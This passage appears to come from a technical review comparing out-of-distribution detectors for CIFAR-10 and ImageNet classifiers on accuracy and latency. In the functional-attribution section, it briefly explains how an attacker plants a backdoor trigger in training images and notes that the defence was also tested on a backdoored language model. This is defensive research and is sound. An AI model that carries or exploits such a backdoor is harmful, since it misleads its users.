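Park and colleagues also prove that the expected trace is higher for OOD images in a two-class model with normally distributed features. But the proof assumes that the average OOD features lie no further along the classifier's preferred direction than the average ID features, which is close to assuming that the classifier is less confident about OOD images. They describe the result as intuition rather than a guarantee.

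### Partial normalisation and masked logits

Long feature vectors produce large logits, which push the softmax towards certainty and the trace towards zero. FOLD counters this by shortening the features before it computes the probabilities:

z̃ = z / ‖z‖^α

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 every vector has length 1. Values in between keep some of the information in the length.

Park and colleagues choose α in two ways. Standard FOLD tries ten values and keeps the one with the best AUROC on OpenOOD's reserved OOD images. AutoFOLD needs only ID images. Given an image of a cat, for example, it sets the cat logit to minus infinity and treats the result as an image from an unknown class. It then picks the α that best separates the original images from their masked versions.

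For example, a cat image with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight classes has a trace of 0.28 if the weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Masking the cat logit leaves "dog" with 72% of the probability and raises the trace to 0.48, so the masked image correctly looks more OOD.

On CIFAR-10, AutoFOLD and FOLD gave identical results, equal to those for α = 1. Masking was less reliable on CIFAR-100, where AutoFOLD's AUROC was 79.76%, compared with 81.94% for FOLD and 80.15% for plain energy. A masked image of a cat still has the features of a cat, so it may be a poor substitute for an image of an unfamiliar object.

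### What normalisation does for softmax confidence

On CIFAR-10, FOLD has a slightly higher AUROC than KNN (92.46% against 92.19%) but a worse FPR95 (29.43% against 27.52%). The AUROC lead comes entirely from Places365, where FOLD reaches 93.46% and KNN 91.77%. Over the other five sets, KNN averages 92.28% and FOLD 92.26%. On near-OOD images, where KNN had the best AUROC in OpenOOD v1.5, both have 90.64%. Differences this small could easily change with another training run.

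The paper's ablation suggests that the curvature has little to do with this. It applies the same normalisation to softmax confidence (MSP):

| Normalisation on CIFAR-10 | MSP AUROC | MSP FPR95 | FOLD AUROC | FOLD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 89.83% | 37.21% | 89.72% | 51.40% |
| Partial | 91.92% | 28.22% | 92.42% | 29.22% |
| Full (α = 1) | 92.01% | 27.84% | 92.46% | 29.43% |

Without normalisation, FOLD is no better than MSP. With full normalisation, MSP comes within 0.2 points of KNN's AUROC and 0.4 points of its FPR95. KNN also normalises features, so most of its advantage over plain MSP in OpenOOD seems to come from normalisation rather than from the nearest-neighbour search.

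Normalised MSP needs very little computation. The classifier already has the logits, so a detector can subtract each class's constant b_c, divide by the length of the features and add the constant back:

new logit = (old logit − b_c) / ‖z‖ + b_c

This takes 512 multiplications to compute the length, plus a second softmax. It needs no stored features, no training images and no tuning. Judging by these averages, KNN's extra storage and search time would bring almost no benefit on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

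It is too early to discard KNN, because the ablation gives only an average over six OOD sets and KNN may still be better on some of them. The ablation also gives only the OOD-positive FPR95, the convention that favours MSP. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, plain MSP let through almost twice as many OOD images as KNN on Liu and Qin's own ResNet-18, and normalisation may not fix that. An operator who sets the threshold from ID images should measure this error rate before switching from KNN.

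Normalised MSP beats NCI by 1.5 points of AUROC on the OpenOOD networks, even though NCI also removes the effect of feature length. This may be because NCI measures length from the training mean, while normalised MSP measures it from zero. Suppose the mean has length 5, and the features of two images differ from it by 10 and by 1 in the direction of the cat weights, at right angles to the mean. NCI gives both images the same score. After normalisation, the component in the cat direction is 10/√125 = 0.89 for the first image and 1/√26 = 0.20 for the second, so normalised MSP can give low confidence to an image with only weak evidence of a cat.

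Park and colleagues timed FOLD on ImageNet-1K, not CIFAR-10. On an A100 GPU with batches of 256 images, it took about as long as a standard forward pass. The same is probably true on CIFAR-10, because FOLD needs only the length of the features and roughly a hundred more multiplications if the operator stores the products of the weight vectors in advance. NCI, which also computes one vector length, added 0.01 ms.

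### Why full normalisation fails on ImageNet-200

On the larger ImageNet-200, full normalisation reduced FOLD's AUROC from 87.81% to 62.23% and the energy detector's from 87.51% to 64.92%. Park and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the length of the features. They argue that direction is enough to separate ten simple classes, but that length carries useful detail when the images are more varied. They found that α near 0.2 works better on ImageNet.

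The number of classes is a better explanation than lost information, which can't be the main cause because MSP loses the same information and its AUROC rose slightly, from 87.41% to 87.65%. Normalised features give small logits, and the energy of 200 small logits depends mostly on their average. The table compares an image with one logit of 2 and the rest zero to an image whose logits are all zero. The trace again assumes perpendicular weights of length 1.

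| Score | 10 classes, one logit of 2 | 10 classes, all zero | 200 classes, one logit of 2 | 200 classes, all zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 45% | 10% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Energy | 2.80 | 2.30 | 5.33 | 5.30 |
| FOLD's trace | 0.763 | 0.900 | 0.994 | 0.995 |

With 200 classes, having one clearly highest logit adds only 0.03 to the energy. Raising every logit by 0.03 would have the same effect, so small shifts that carry no information about the image can hide the signal. MSP doesn't change when all logits shift together. The trace differs by only 0.001, and small differences in the lengths of the weight vectors can outweigh that.

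Partial normalisation avoids the problem by keeping the logits larger. With it, FOLD scored 88.65% on ImageNet-200 and MSP scored 88.31%, both better than without normalisation. MSP is the safer choice for full normalisation with many classes.

### Class centroids blended with softmax confidence

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied whether moving an image's features towards the training features improves detection. They needed a baseline that leaves the features where they are, and built one from class centroids and MSP. For CIFAR-10, they normalise the features of 80 training images per class, average them within each class and normalise the averages. The centroid score is the cosine similarity between a new image's features and the nearest centroid. They put this score and MSP on a common scale using ID images, then combine them:

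score = 0.8 × centroid score + 0.2 × MSP

They chose the weight of 0.8 on ImageNet, and it brings no benefit on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 48.17% | 90.73% | 31.72% |
| Centroid–MSP | 89.27% | 38.15% | 91.58% | 28.18% |
| Centroids alone | 89.35% | 38.16% | 91.62% | 28.24% |
| Centroids from all training images (CTM) | 89.49% | 37.29% | 91.68% | 27.76% |
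| KNN | 90.64% | 34.00% | 92.96% | 24.28% |

Blending two scores helps when they make different mistakes. On OOD validation images, the correlation between MSP and the centroid score was 0.88 for the CIFAR-10 classifier but only 0.41 for an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the blend did beat both scores.

CTM is the cosine method that Nguyen and colleagues tested on older OOD sets, where it nearly matched KNN. On the OpenOOD sets, its AUROC is 1.2 points lower than KNN's on near-OOD and 1.3 points lower on far-OOD, which is a small loss given that it stores ten averages instead of 50,000 images. But normalised MSP has a higher average AUROC than CTM (92.01% against 90.95%) and stores no averages.

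Wang and Xiao timed the detectors on an RTX 4090 D, processing one image at a time and including the network's forward pass. Centroid–MSP took 1.041 times as long as MSP on CIFAR-10, and CTM took 0.994 times as long. CTM requires slightly more computation than MSP, so its apparent speed advantage must be measurement error. Some of centroid–MSP's 4% increase may also be error.

### Bounding boxes around the training features

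The largest gain over KNN comes from BBAS, which uses the last two convolutional layers as well as the penultimate features. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. BBAS records the range of values that training images produce inside the network and measures how far a new image's values fall outside that range. Each channel in a convolutional layer has one value for each position in the image, and BBAS summarises these values by their minimum, their maximum and the fraction that are positive.

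During setup, BBAS divides the training images of each class into clusters of images with similar fractions. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images, or about 70 for a CIFAR-10 class. For each cluster, BBAS stores the lowest and highest value of every summary and every penultimate feature, which together form a box.

The detector scores a new image against each box of its predicted class and keeps the lowest score. The score is either the number of values outside the box's limits or the total distance by which they fall outside. If a box allows 0.1 to 0.4 for one value and 0.2 to 0.6 for another, an image with values 0.5 and 0.3 scores 1 by the first measure and 0.1 by the second.

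The table uses the distance version of BBAS. The FPR95 figures are averages over all six OOD sets.

| Detector on OpenOOD's ResNet-18s | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI | 88.79% | 91.30% | 36.27% |
| Centroid–MSP | 89.27% | 91.58% | 31.50% |
| FOLD | 90.64% | 93.37% | 29.43% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 27.52% |
| BBAS | 90.70% | 95.15% | 23.12% |

BBAS matches KNN's AUROC on near-OOD images and beats it by 2.2 points on far-OOD, where its FPR95 is 17.62% against KNN's 24.27%. The far-OOD lead comes from the convolutional layers. Yahiaoui and colleagues measured AUROCs of 90.04% on near-OOD and 92.52% on far-OOD, both slightly below KNN, when they used the counting version of the score and put boxes around the penultimate features alone. Adding the last two convolutional layers raised far-OOD AUROC to 94.47%, and adding the last four raised it to 95.45%. Near-OOD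 AUROC stayed between 90.0% and 90.8% in all these configurations.

This pattern makes sense because earlier layers respond to edges and colours, which set only the far-OOD images apart. KNN used only the penultimate features and might improve with the same extra layers, so the comparison doesn't show that boxes are better than neighbours. Extra layers don't always help, though. In OpenOOD, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector did much worse than the single-layer version.

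BBAS needs less storage and arithmetic than KNN. If both convolutional layers have 512 channels, as in a standard ResNet-18, BBAS checks 3,584 values. The boxes for all ten classes then take about 20 megabytes, a fifth of what KNN stores. Scoring an image takes about 250,000 range checks, compared with 25.6 million multiply-adds for KNN.

Yahiaoui and colleagues report running times only for CIFAR-100. Setup took 60 seconds. Running the network on the test data took 4 seconds, and scoring added 0.8 seconds (20%). Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images and therefore about 22 boxes, against 70 for CIFAR-10. If scoring time is proportional to the number of boxes per class, scoring would add about 64% on CIFAR-10, far more than NCI or normalised MSP adds. A faster implementation could reduce that, since the checks are simple comparisons that a GPU can do in parallel.

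## Iterative detectors and detectors that run the network many times

The fastest detectors on CIFAR-10 add almost no time to a single run of the network. Others run it up to 2,000 times per image or search for a score step by step. The extra time is justified only if these detectors beat KNN and the single-pass scores by more than the benchmark's error, or if they provide another benefit, such as explaining why an image looks unfamiliar.

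### How the time grows

If each of a detector's S steps needs a forward and a backward pass, then

added latency ≈ S × (time of a forward pass + time of a backward pass).

ODIN's single gradient step took 0.81 ms on Liu and Qin's Tesla T4, so a hundred steps would take about 81 ms. A detector that runs M copies of the network without gradients adds about M − 1 forward passes, so 50 copies would add about 26 ms at 0.53 ms per pass.

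Repeating only the later layers costs less, though the number of steps can still dominate, as it did in the 992.2 ms boundary search.

A single 32×32 image uses only a fraction of a large GPU, so several copies of a network can process it in parallel in little more time than one copy takes. Once the GPU is full, doubling the number of copies doubles the time. Steps that start from the previous step's result can't run in parallel for the same image, so batching images lowers only the average time per image, not the latency of each one.

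### Counterfactual distance

A counterfactual is a slightly changed input that makes the classifier choose a different class. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use the size of the change as an OOD score. Their formula has the same shape as fDBD's:

score = (1/9) × Σ ‖CF(z, c) − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

Here CF(z, c) is a counterfactual for class c. This detector searches for an actual point in class c, whereas fDBD calculates each distance from the logits.

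The search can work on pixels, where z is the image and checking each candidate takes a full forward pass, or on the penultimate features, where each check runs only the last layer. Stoica and colleagues found the feature version faster and better at separating ID from OOD images, and they report accuracy figures only for that version.

The two search methods tested were NNCE and NICE. NNCE takes the nearest training image that the classifier assigns to class c. NICE starts from the new image's own features and swaps in values from that neighbour until the prediction changes. In the three-class example used for fDBD, suppose the nearest class 2 neighbour of the point (4, 1) is (1, 5). NNCE gives a distance of 5. Swapping only the second value gives (4, 5), which already belongs to class 2, so NICE gives a distance of 4. Both are larger than the actual distance to the boundary, which is 2.12.

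The table shows AUROCs on OpenOOD's three ResNet-18s.

| OOD set | KNN | fDBD | Counterfactual, NICE | Counterfactual, NNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.77% | 92.93% | 98.66% | 98.55% |
| iSUN | 94.57% | 94.57% | 97.18% | 97.01% |
| Textures | 93.16% | 93.13% | 91.34% | 88.99% |
| Places365 | 91.77% | 92.01% | 86.79% | 80.49% |
| Average | 93.07% | 93.16% | 93.50% | 91.26% |

(The published average for KNN is 89.24%, but its four entries average 93.07%.)

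NICE's 0.3-point lead over fDBD is too small to mean much, especially without standard deviations. NICE does much better on some test sets and much worse on others, and these differences nearly cancel, so a different choice of test sets could change which method ranks first. The four sets include neither CIFAR-100 nor Tiny ImageNet, so near-OOD accuracy is unknown.

NICE has a slightly worse FPR95 than fDBD (25.80% against 23.81%). Stoica and colleagues define FPR95 with ID images as positive. But their figure for softmax confidence on SVHN, 25.43%, nearly matches OpenOOD's, which is calculated with OOD images as positive, so at least their baseline figures seem to use that definition too.

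In effect, the detector measures how far an image lies from real training images of the other classes, which makes it similar to KNN. The gain on house numbers can't come from measuring the distance to the decision boundary more precisely, because fDBD's formula is already almost exact and both searches overshoot the boundary. On CIFAR-10 images, the average score was 0.32 with NNCE and 0.14 with NICE, so NNCE's distances are more than twice as long as they need to be.

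fDBD averages 92.7% here over SVHN, Textures and Places365, level with KNN's 92.6%. When Liu and Qin ran it on the OpenOOD networks, it trailed KNN by almost three points. If both groups used the same networks, a fault in Liu and Qin's run now seems the best explanation for that gap, and it could have lowered NCI's results too.

Stoica and colleagues timed only NNCE, and only on CIFAR-100. Scoring took 8.74 ms per image on a 28-core CPU when the search covered all classes, and 2.24 ms when it covered the 25 most probable ones. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in fewer classes, so a full search on it should take about as long. NICE, the more accurate method on CIFAR-10, has no published time. Stoica and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet-200 experiment because of its running time.

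The search does provide an explanation. In one example, a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3. The detector retrieved the closest training images of each class, which showed that the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s but didn't look much like either. A person could conclude that the image shows a new digit rather than a badly written 2 or 3. Stoica and colleagues have not yet tested whether such explanations help users. KNN stores the same training features, so it could also show the nearest training images.

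### Deep ensembles and Perturb and Correct

A deep ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on images like the training data and disagree on others. If one network gives "cat" 95% and another gives "dog" 95%, their average is close to an even split. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out the averaged probabilities are, and a high value suggests an OOD image.

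Training 50 networks takes 50 times as long as training one. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds the whole group from a single trained network:

1. Add random noise to the weights of one convolutional layer. The noise is a random mixture of 20 fixed directions.
2. Run some CIFAR-10 training images through the altered layer.
3. Refit the next convolutional layer by least squares, so that its outputs for those images match the original network's.
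4. Repeat with new noise until there are 50 versions, average their probabilities and use the entropy as the score.

The correction in step 3 cancels the noise only for images whose features behave like those of the training images. Suppose a layer produces two features, a and b, that are equal in every training image, and the next layer adds them. One version of the network changes a to a + 0.2b, and another changes it to a − 0.2b. Many pairs of new weights restore the sum for training images, and the method uses the pair closest to the original weights, which is 0.90 and 0.92 in the first version and 1.10 and 1.12 in the second.

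For a training image with a = b = 1, both versions return the original output of 2. For an OOD image with a = 1 and b = 3, the original output is 4, but the two versions return 4.20 and 3.80. Their outputs differ because this image breaks the pattern the correction relies on. An OOD image that follows the pattern would produce matching outputs, so the detector would miss it.

The real correction also has many possible solutions, because each version uses about 51 images, which give roughly 820 equations for the 4,609 weights behind each output channel. A small penalty on changing the weights picks one solution, and Quint found that the fit fails without it. Doubling the noise from the chosen level reduced classification accuracy to about 35%. No OOD images were used to choose these settings.

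Quint tested the method on three training runs of a ResNet-18 variant, using OpenOOD's six OOD sets. OOD images are probably the positive class in the FPR95 figures, as in OpenOOD v1.5.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb and Correct, 50 members | 91.55% ± 0.13 | 33.08% | 95.09% ± 0.50 | 18.15% |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 91.10% ± 0.03 | 40.39% | 94.63% ± 0.14 | 19.49% |
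| ReAct with energy | 88.63% ± 0.15 | 54.39% | 92.50% ± 1.20 | 29.78% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.98% ± 0.11 | 66.30% | 93.25% ± 0.26 | 38.30% |

On far-OOD images, the 0.46-point lead over the deep ensemble is smaller than the spread between runs. The near-OOD lead is more convincing, particularly the seven-point difference in FPR95. The deep ensemble classifies more accurately, at 96.56% against 95.59%.

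The published latencies, both for 50 members, are 7.53 ms per image for Perturb and Correct and 7.26 ms for a deep ensemble. The deep ensemble's accuracy figures, however, are for five members, which should take about 0.73 ms. The ensemble in the table is therefore roughly ten times faster than Perturb and Correct, which narrowly beats it in detection accuracy. Quint does not report the accuracy of a 50-member deep ensemble.

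There is no KNN result on these networks either. Perturb and Correct beats KNN's OpenOOD results by 0.9 points of AUROC on near-OOD and 2.1 on far-OOD, but Quint trained the classifier for 300 epochs, compared with OpenOOD's 100, and used stronger image augmentation. ReAct scores 1.5 and 2.1 points higher on this classifier than on OpenOOD's, and Mahalanobis distance scores more than three points higher on both groups. KNN could easily gain as much, which would erase the lead. Running KNN on the same three networks would show whether the 50 forward passes improve on it.

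Quint measured the latencies in batches of 256 images on an unspecified GPU. At 7.53 ms per image, a batch takes about 1.9 seconds. The noise enters in the final stage of the network, which accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic, so all 50 versions could share one run through the earlier stages. That would cut the total arithmetic by almost three quarters, and the time to perhaps 2 ms per image.

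Sharing kept the system nearly as fast as the plain classifier on ImageNet, where Quint altered only the last block of a Vision Transformer. With 20 versions of that block, the system processed 98.4 images per second, compared with 100.4 for the plain classifier.

In the same experiment, the ensemble also lowered calibration error (the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy) from 9.1% to 5.4%, while accuracy dropped by only 0.24 points. Some of this improvement may be due to a temperature that Quint fitted for the ensemble, which can also be done for a single network. Mahalanobis distance was better at OOD detection, with AUROCs of 78.82% on near-OOD and 92.55% on far-OOD, compared with 76.49% and 87.89% for the ensemble.

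The clear advantage of Perturb and Correct over a deep ensemble of the same size is in training time and storage. It adds at most 100 seconds to the 8,010 seconds needed to train one CIFAR-10 network, while training 50 networks would take more than four and a half days. Stored compactly, it takes 43 megabytes instead of about 2.1 gigabytes.

### Functional attribution

Functional attribution also compares many versions of a network, but it measures how the outputs for different images change together across those versions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) assume that if a network uses the same parts to process two images, its outputs for both should change in similar ways when its weights change. If the output for a new image changes differently from the outputs for every image in a trusted set, the network is probably processing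 the new image in an unusual way.

The method takes a random walk around the trained weights w*. Each step is

new w = w − (ε/2) × [scaled loss gradient + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × random noise.

The gradient, computed on a batch of ID images, keeps the network accurate, and the γ term pulls the weights back towards w*. After each of 2,000 steps, the detector records how far each image's ten class probabilities have moved from their original values, which gives each image a trace of 2,000 numbers.

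The online version compares a new image's trace with those of 1,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images and averages the results. It uses the concordance correlation coefficient:

concordance = 2 × covariance / [variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²]

Unlike ordinary correlation, concordance accounts for differences in scale. If one trace has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other is exactly twice as large throughout, their correlation is 1 but their concordance is 0.44. This helps because unusual images are often more sensitive to changes in the weights.

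The offline version needs all the test images at once. It also compares them with each other, places images with similar traces close together on a map, and scores each test image by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted images.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 86.5% | 90.4% |
| Functional attribution, offline | 85.2% | 93.9% |
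| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% |

The online version scores below plain softmax confidence on both groups, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues call it competitive. The offline version beats KNN by 0.9 points on far-OOD and trails it by 5.4 on near-OOD. The paper gives no standard deviations or FPR95, so it is unclear whether the far-OOD lead would hold in another training run. Like AdaODD's gain, the lead may also depend on the test containing many similar OOD images, which can form their own cluster on the map.

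Running 2,000 steps on 12,000 images took about 25 minutes on an H100 GPU, an average of roughly 120 ms per image in a very large batch. An image processed alone still needs 2,000 forward passes, which would take more than a second at 0.53 ms per pass.

The random walk doesn't depend on the new image, so an operator could run it in advance and store the weights. That would remove the backward passes from the latency and let the forward passes run in parallel. But 2,000 copies of a ResNet-18 take up about 89 gigabytes. Reducing the steps to 250 would cut this to 11 gigabytes and the average time to about 15 ms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that 250 steps were nearly as good, though they tested this on backdoors, not OOD images.

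The method is mainly meant to defend against backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding training images with a hidden trigger, such as a faint pattern, so that the network later gives the attacker's chosen label to any image with that trigger. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with the trigger in 5% of images, the best online version averaged 0.963 and the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.931, on a score that rises when a defence stops the attack and falls when it reduces accuracy.

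An attacker can also train a network so that its features look normal when the trigger is present, which defeats detectors that inspect features. Functional attribution still worked in such a test on a language model. An operator worried about tampering might accept 120 ms of latency for that protection, but the CIFAR-10 results don't justify it for OOD detection alone.

### Reconstruction with diffusion models

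A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. A detector can add noise to an image, use the model to remove it, and compare the result with the original. A model trained only on ID images should restore them more faithfully than other images.

Early versions did this with pixels, which is slow. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved the process to features. They take 720 features from five stages of an EfficientNet-b4, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and add noise:

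noisy features = √ā × features + √(1 − ā) × random noise

Here ā falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. A second network with 16 blocks then estimates the original features, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the original and restored features of each stage. Moderate noise, at about step 3 to 10 of 100, worked best because the network restored all features well at lower noise levels and poorly at higher ones.

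With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, a pixel-based diffusion detector processed 11.4 images per second (an average of 88 ms per image) and had an average AUROC of 78.2% over seven OOD sets. The feature-based version processed 999 images per second (1 ms per image) and had an average AUROC of 99.7%.

In a second comparison, all the detectors ran on EfficientNet-b4. The feature version processed 961 images per second, against 920 for KNN and 1,061 for softmax confidence, so the reconstruction added about 0.1 ms per image. Its average AUROC was 99.34%, compared with 92.67% for KNN and 94.74% for softmax confidence.

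These margins are far larger than chance could produce, but they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform with a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's. The six OOD sets include iSUN and a downsized version of LSUN, and the detector scored 100% on Textures, which suggests that differences in image quality made the task easier. None of the sets was near-OOD. Someone using a ResNet-18 would also have to run EfficientNet-b4, so the added latency would be the full millisecond, not 0.1 ms.

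### Updating the network during use

*AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) takes extra time because it trains the network on the images it receives after deployment, so it isn't strictly a post-hoc detector. It first compares each image's softmax confidence with two cut-offs. An image above the upper cut-off counts as ID and replaces the stored example of its class. An image below the lower one counts as OOD and triggers an update of the network's last block.

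The update minimises three terms. The first pushes the class probabilities for the supposed OOD image towards an even split, the second keeps the ten stored examples correctly classified, and the third penalises predictions that differ from the original network's. Without the last two terms, the network becomes less accurate at its original classification task. On CIFAR-100, learning from supposed OOD images alone reduced classification accuracy from 77.5% to 65.9%.

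On six older OOD sets with a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, AUTO had an ID-positive FPR95 of 6.47% and an AUROC of 98.64%, compared with 36.71% and 94.15% for KNN. AUTO barely changed the ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images but lowered a WideResNet's by 1.2 points.

A gap of 30 points in FPR95 is well beyond benchmark error, but the test favours AUTO. Half the images in each stream were OOD and came from a single source, so the network could learn to recognise that source. Yang, Liang and colleagues varied the share of OOD images on CIFAR-100:

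| FPR95 on CIFAR-100 | No updates | 10% OOD | 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 78.55% | 44.86% | 19.11% |
| Places365 | 81.50% | 77.80% | 47.54% |

With 10% OOD images, most of the gain on Places365 disappears. Many real systems would see an even smaller share.

AUTO took 3.4 times as long as plain classification on CIFAR-100, or about 17 ms per image instead of 5. Only some images trigger an update, so those must take longer than this average. Each image is scored before the update, so a system could return the answer and then run the update while it waits for the next image, though a car's camera may not leave enough time between images.

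Yang, Liang and colleagues observed that as the network learns from outliers, its confidence falls for all images, including ID ones. A threshold that initially accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images may therefore accept fewer later, so the operator would have to keep checking it against fresh ID images.

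## How latency is timed and how a detector is chosen under a time limit

Two papers can report very different latencies for the same OOD detector and both be correct, because the times may be for single images or large batches, and may include or exclude the network's forward pass. Anyone choosing a detector under a time limit first needs to know how the published times were measured.

### What the timer covers

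| Source | What the time covers | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Qin | Classifier and score, average per image | Tesla T4 GPU |
| Park and colleagues | Forward pass and score, batches of 256 | A100 GPU |
| *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* | Score alone, 100 batches of 200 | RTX 3090 or 4090 GPU |
| *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Classifier and score, one image at a time | Core i7-4790K CPU and GTX 1080 Ti GPU |

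Batch size can affect measured latency more than any other factor. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives 11.6 ms for one CIFAR-10 image with a 100-layer DenseNet on a GTX 1080 Ti. Liu and Qin list 0.87 ms for a DenseNet of the same depth on a T4, a GPU that is no faster at this kind of arithmetic. They don't state a batch size, but their figure is almost certainly an average over large batches.

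For single images, the DenseNet took 11.6 ms on the GPU and a 34-layer ResNet took 4.5 ms. The DenseNet was slower because it has more layers, and a GPU needs some time to launch each layer, however little work the layer contains. Launching takes up most of the time for single images, so the time per layer was similar, at 0.12 ms for the DenseNet and 0.13 ms for the ResNet. On the CPU, where the amount of arithmetic matters more, the ResNet was slower (22.3 ms against 18.1 ms).

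Suppose a network needs 2 ms to launch its layers and 0.5 ms of computation per image. A single image then takes 2.5 ms, and a batch of 200 takes 102 ms, or 0.51 ms per image on average. The 0.53 ms for a ResNet-18 on the T4 is probably also an average over a batch. In a car that processes one image at a time, the classifier should take several milliseconds per image, and the time each detector adds could change too.

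Timing code can also introduce errors, because a program hands work to a GPU and carries on without waiting for the result. If the timer stops before the GPU has finished, it measures only the handover. The remaining time is then counted in the next step that needs a result, so computing a simple score can seem to take as long as running the whole network. To prevent this, the code has to synchronise, or wait for the GPU to finish, before it reads the clock.

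The first run is slow because the software allocates memory and may try several algorithms for each layer. If the first batch takes 2,000 ms and the next 49 take 10 ms each, the average over all 50 is 49.8 ms. Careful testers therefore do some warm-up runs before they start the timer.

Moving data between the CPU and GPU takes little time, since a CIFAR-10 image is about 12 kilobytes and its 512 features are about 2 kilobytes. But a detector that computes its score on the CPU has to wait until the GPU has computed the features and sent them.

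Setup time is usually short and matters only to an operator who retrains the classifier often. KNN, ViM and fDBD all need the features of the 50,000 training images. Computing them takes about 27 seconds at 0.53 ms per image. On the CPU in the 2020 test, at 18.1 ms per image, it would take 15 minutes.

### Timing the score alone

Starting the timer after the forward pass measures only the detector's own work, but it can leave out another delay. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* introduces DART, which keeps one running average of features that look ID and another of features that look OOD, and updates both with every batch. Computing its score takes 0.02% as much arithmetic as a ResNet-50 forward pass, and it stores 0.04 megabytes.

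The measured latency doesn't include the wait for a batch to fill. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs 6.7 seconds to fill a batch of 200. DART can also update its averages one image at a time after a short start-up phase, but this can make it less accurate. With an ImageNet classifier and photographs of places as the OOD set, its AUROC was 96.3% with batches of 200 but 76.1% with single images, even after a start-up set of 200.

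The same paper counts the extra arithmetic of other detectors on ImageNet as a share of one ResNet-50 forward pass. KNN needs 64%, ViM 0.06%, and a Mahalanobis detector on normalised features 113%. Rescaling the features once, instead of separately for each of the 1,000 classes, would reduce the Mahalanobis detector's share to about 0.15%. These shares predict running time poorly. In Liu and Qin's ImageNet runs, ViM took 9.55 ms, about 40% longer than fDBD's 6.81 ms, even though ViM adds only 0.06% more arithmetic to the forward pass.

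### Why ODIN's overhead ranges from nothing to fourteenfold

ODIN always runs a forward pass, a backward pass to alter the image, and another forward pass, so differences in its reported latency show how much the test conditions matter. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) timed it on 10,000 images with an ImageNet ResNet-18, using energy as the baseline. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* timed only the alteration of the image, so the table adds the time for the final classification to its figures.

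| Test | Baseline | With ODIN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 (Liu and Qin) | 0.53 ms | 1.34 ms | 2.5 |
| T4, CIFAR-10 DenseNet (Liu and Qin) | 0.87 ms | 3.04 ms | 3.5 |
| GTX 1080 Ti, CIFAR-10 DenseNet (*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*) | 11.6 ms | 50.8 ms | 4.4 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, per batch (Guglielmo and Masana) | 18.39 ms | 89.33 ms | 4.9 |
| CPU, CIFAR-10 DenseNet (*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*) | 18.1 ms | 260.5 ms | 14.4 |
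| ImageNet ResNet-50 (copied by Liu and Qin) | 7.04 ms | 7.05 ms | 1.0 |

ODIN should need about three or four times the work of a single forward pass. It runs two forward passes and computes the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which takes about as much work as a third. Standard training code also computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which ODIN doesn't use, and this raises the total to about four. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* puts ODIN's extra work at 300% of a forward pass, which corresponds to a total of four.

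A ratio below 3 is possible if part of the baseline's work, such as moving the images to the GPU, is done only once. The ratio of 14.4 on the CPU is harder to explain, because the amount of arithmetic doesn't depend on the device. The software probably handled backward passes much less efficiently on the CPU. The paper describes altering the image as about ten times slower than the baseline on a CPU and four times slower on a GPU. Its figures for the DenseNet give ratios of 13.4 and 3.4.

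The ratio of 1.0 can't be for the full ODIN method, because a backward pass and another forward pass take more than 0.01 ms. Liu and Qin copied both timings from Sun and colleagues, who probably ran ODIN with its high temperature but without altering the images. Run that way, ODIN ranks images much as energy does. That matches their CIFAR-10 results, where the FPR95s of ODIN and energy differ by less than one point on each of five OOD sets.

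Liu and Qin did alter the images in their CIFAR-10 test, apparently on the same classifier, and got quite different results for ODIN. Its ID-positive FPR95 was 15.1% on iSUN and 61.7% on SVHN, compared with 28.4% and 53.8% for Sun and colleagues. The 7.05 ms is therefore not evidence that ODIN is fast on ImageNet. At 2.5 to 4.9 times that latency, ODIN would take roughly 18 to 34 ms.

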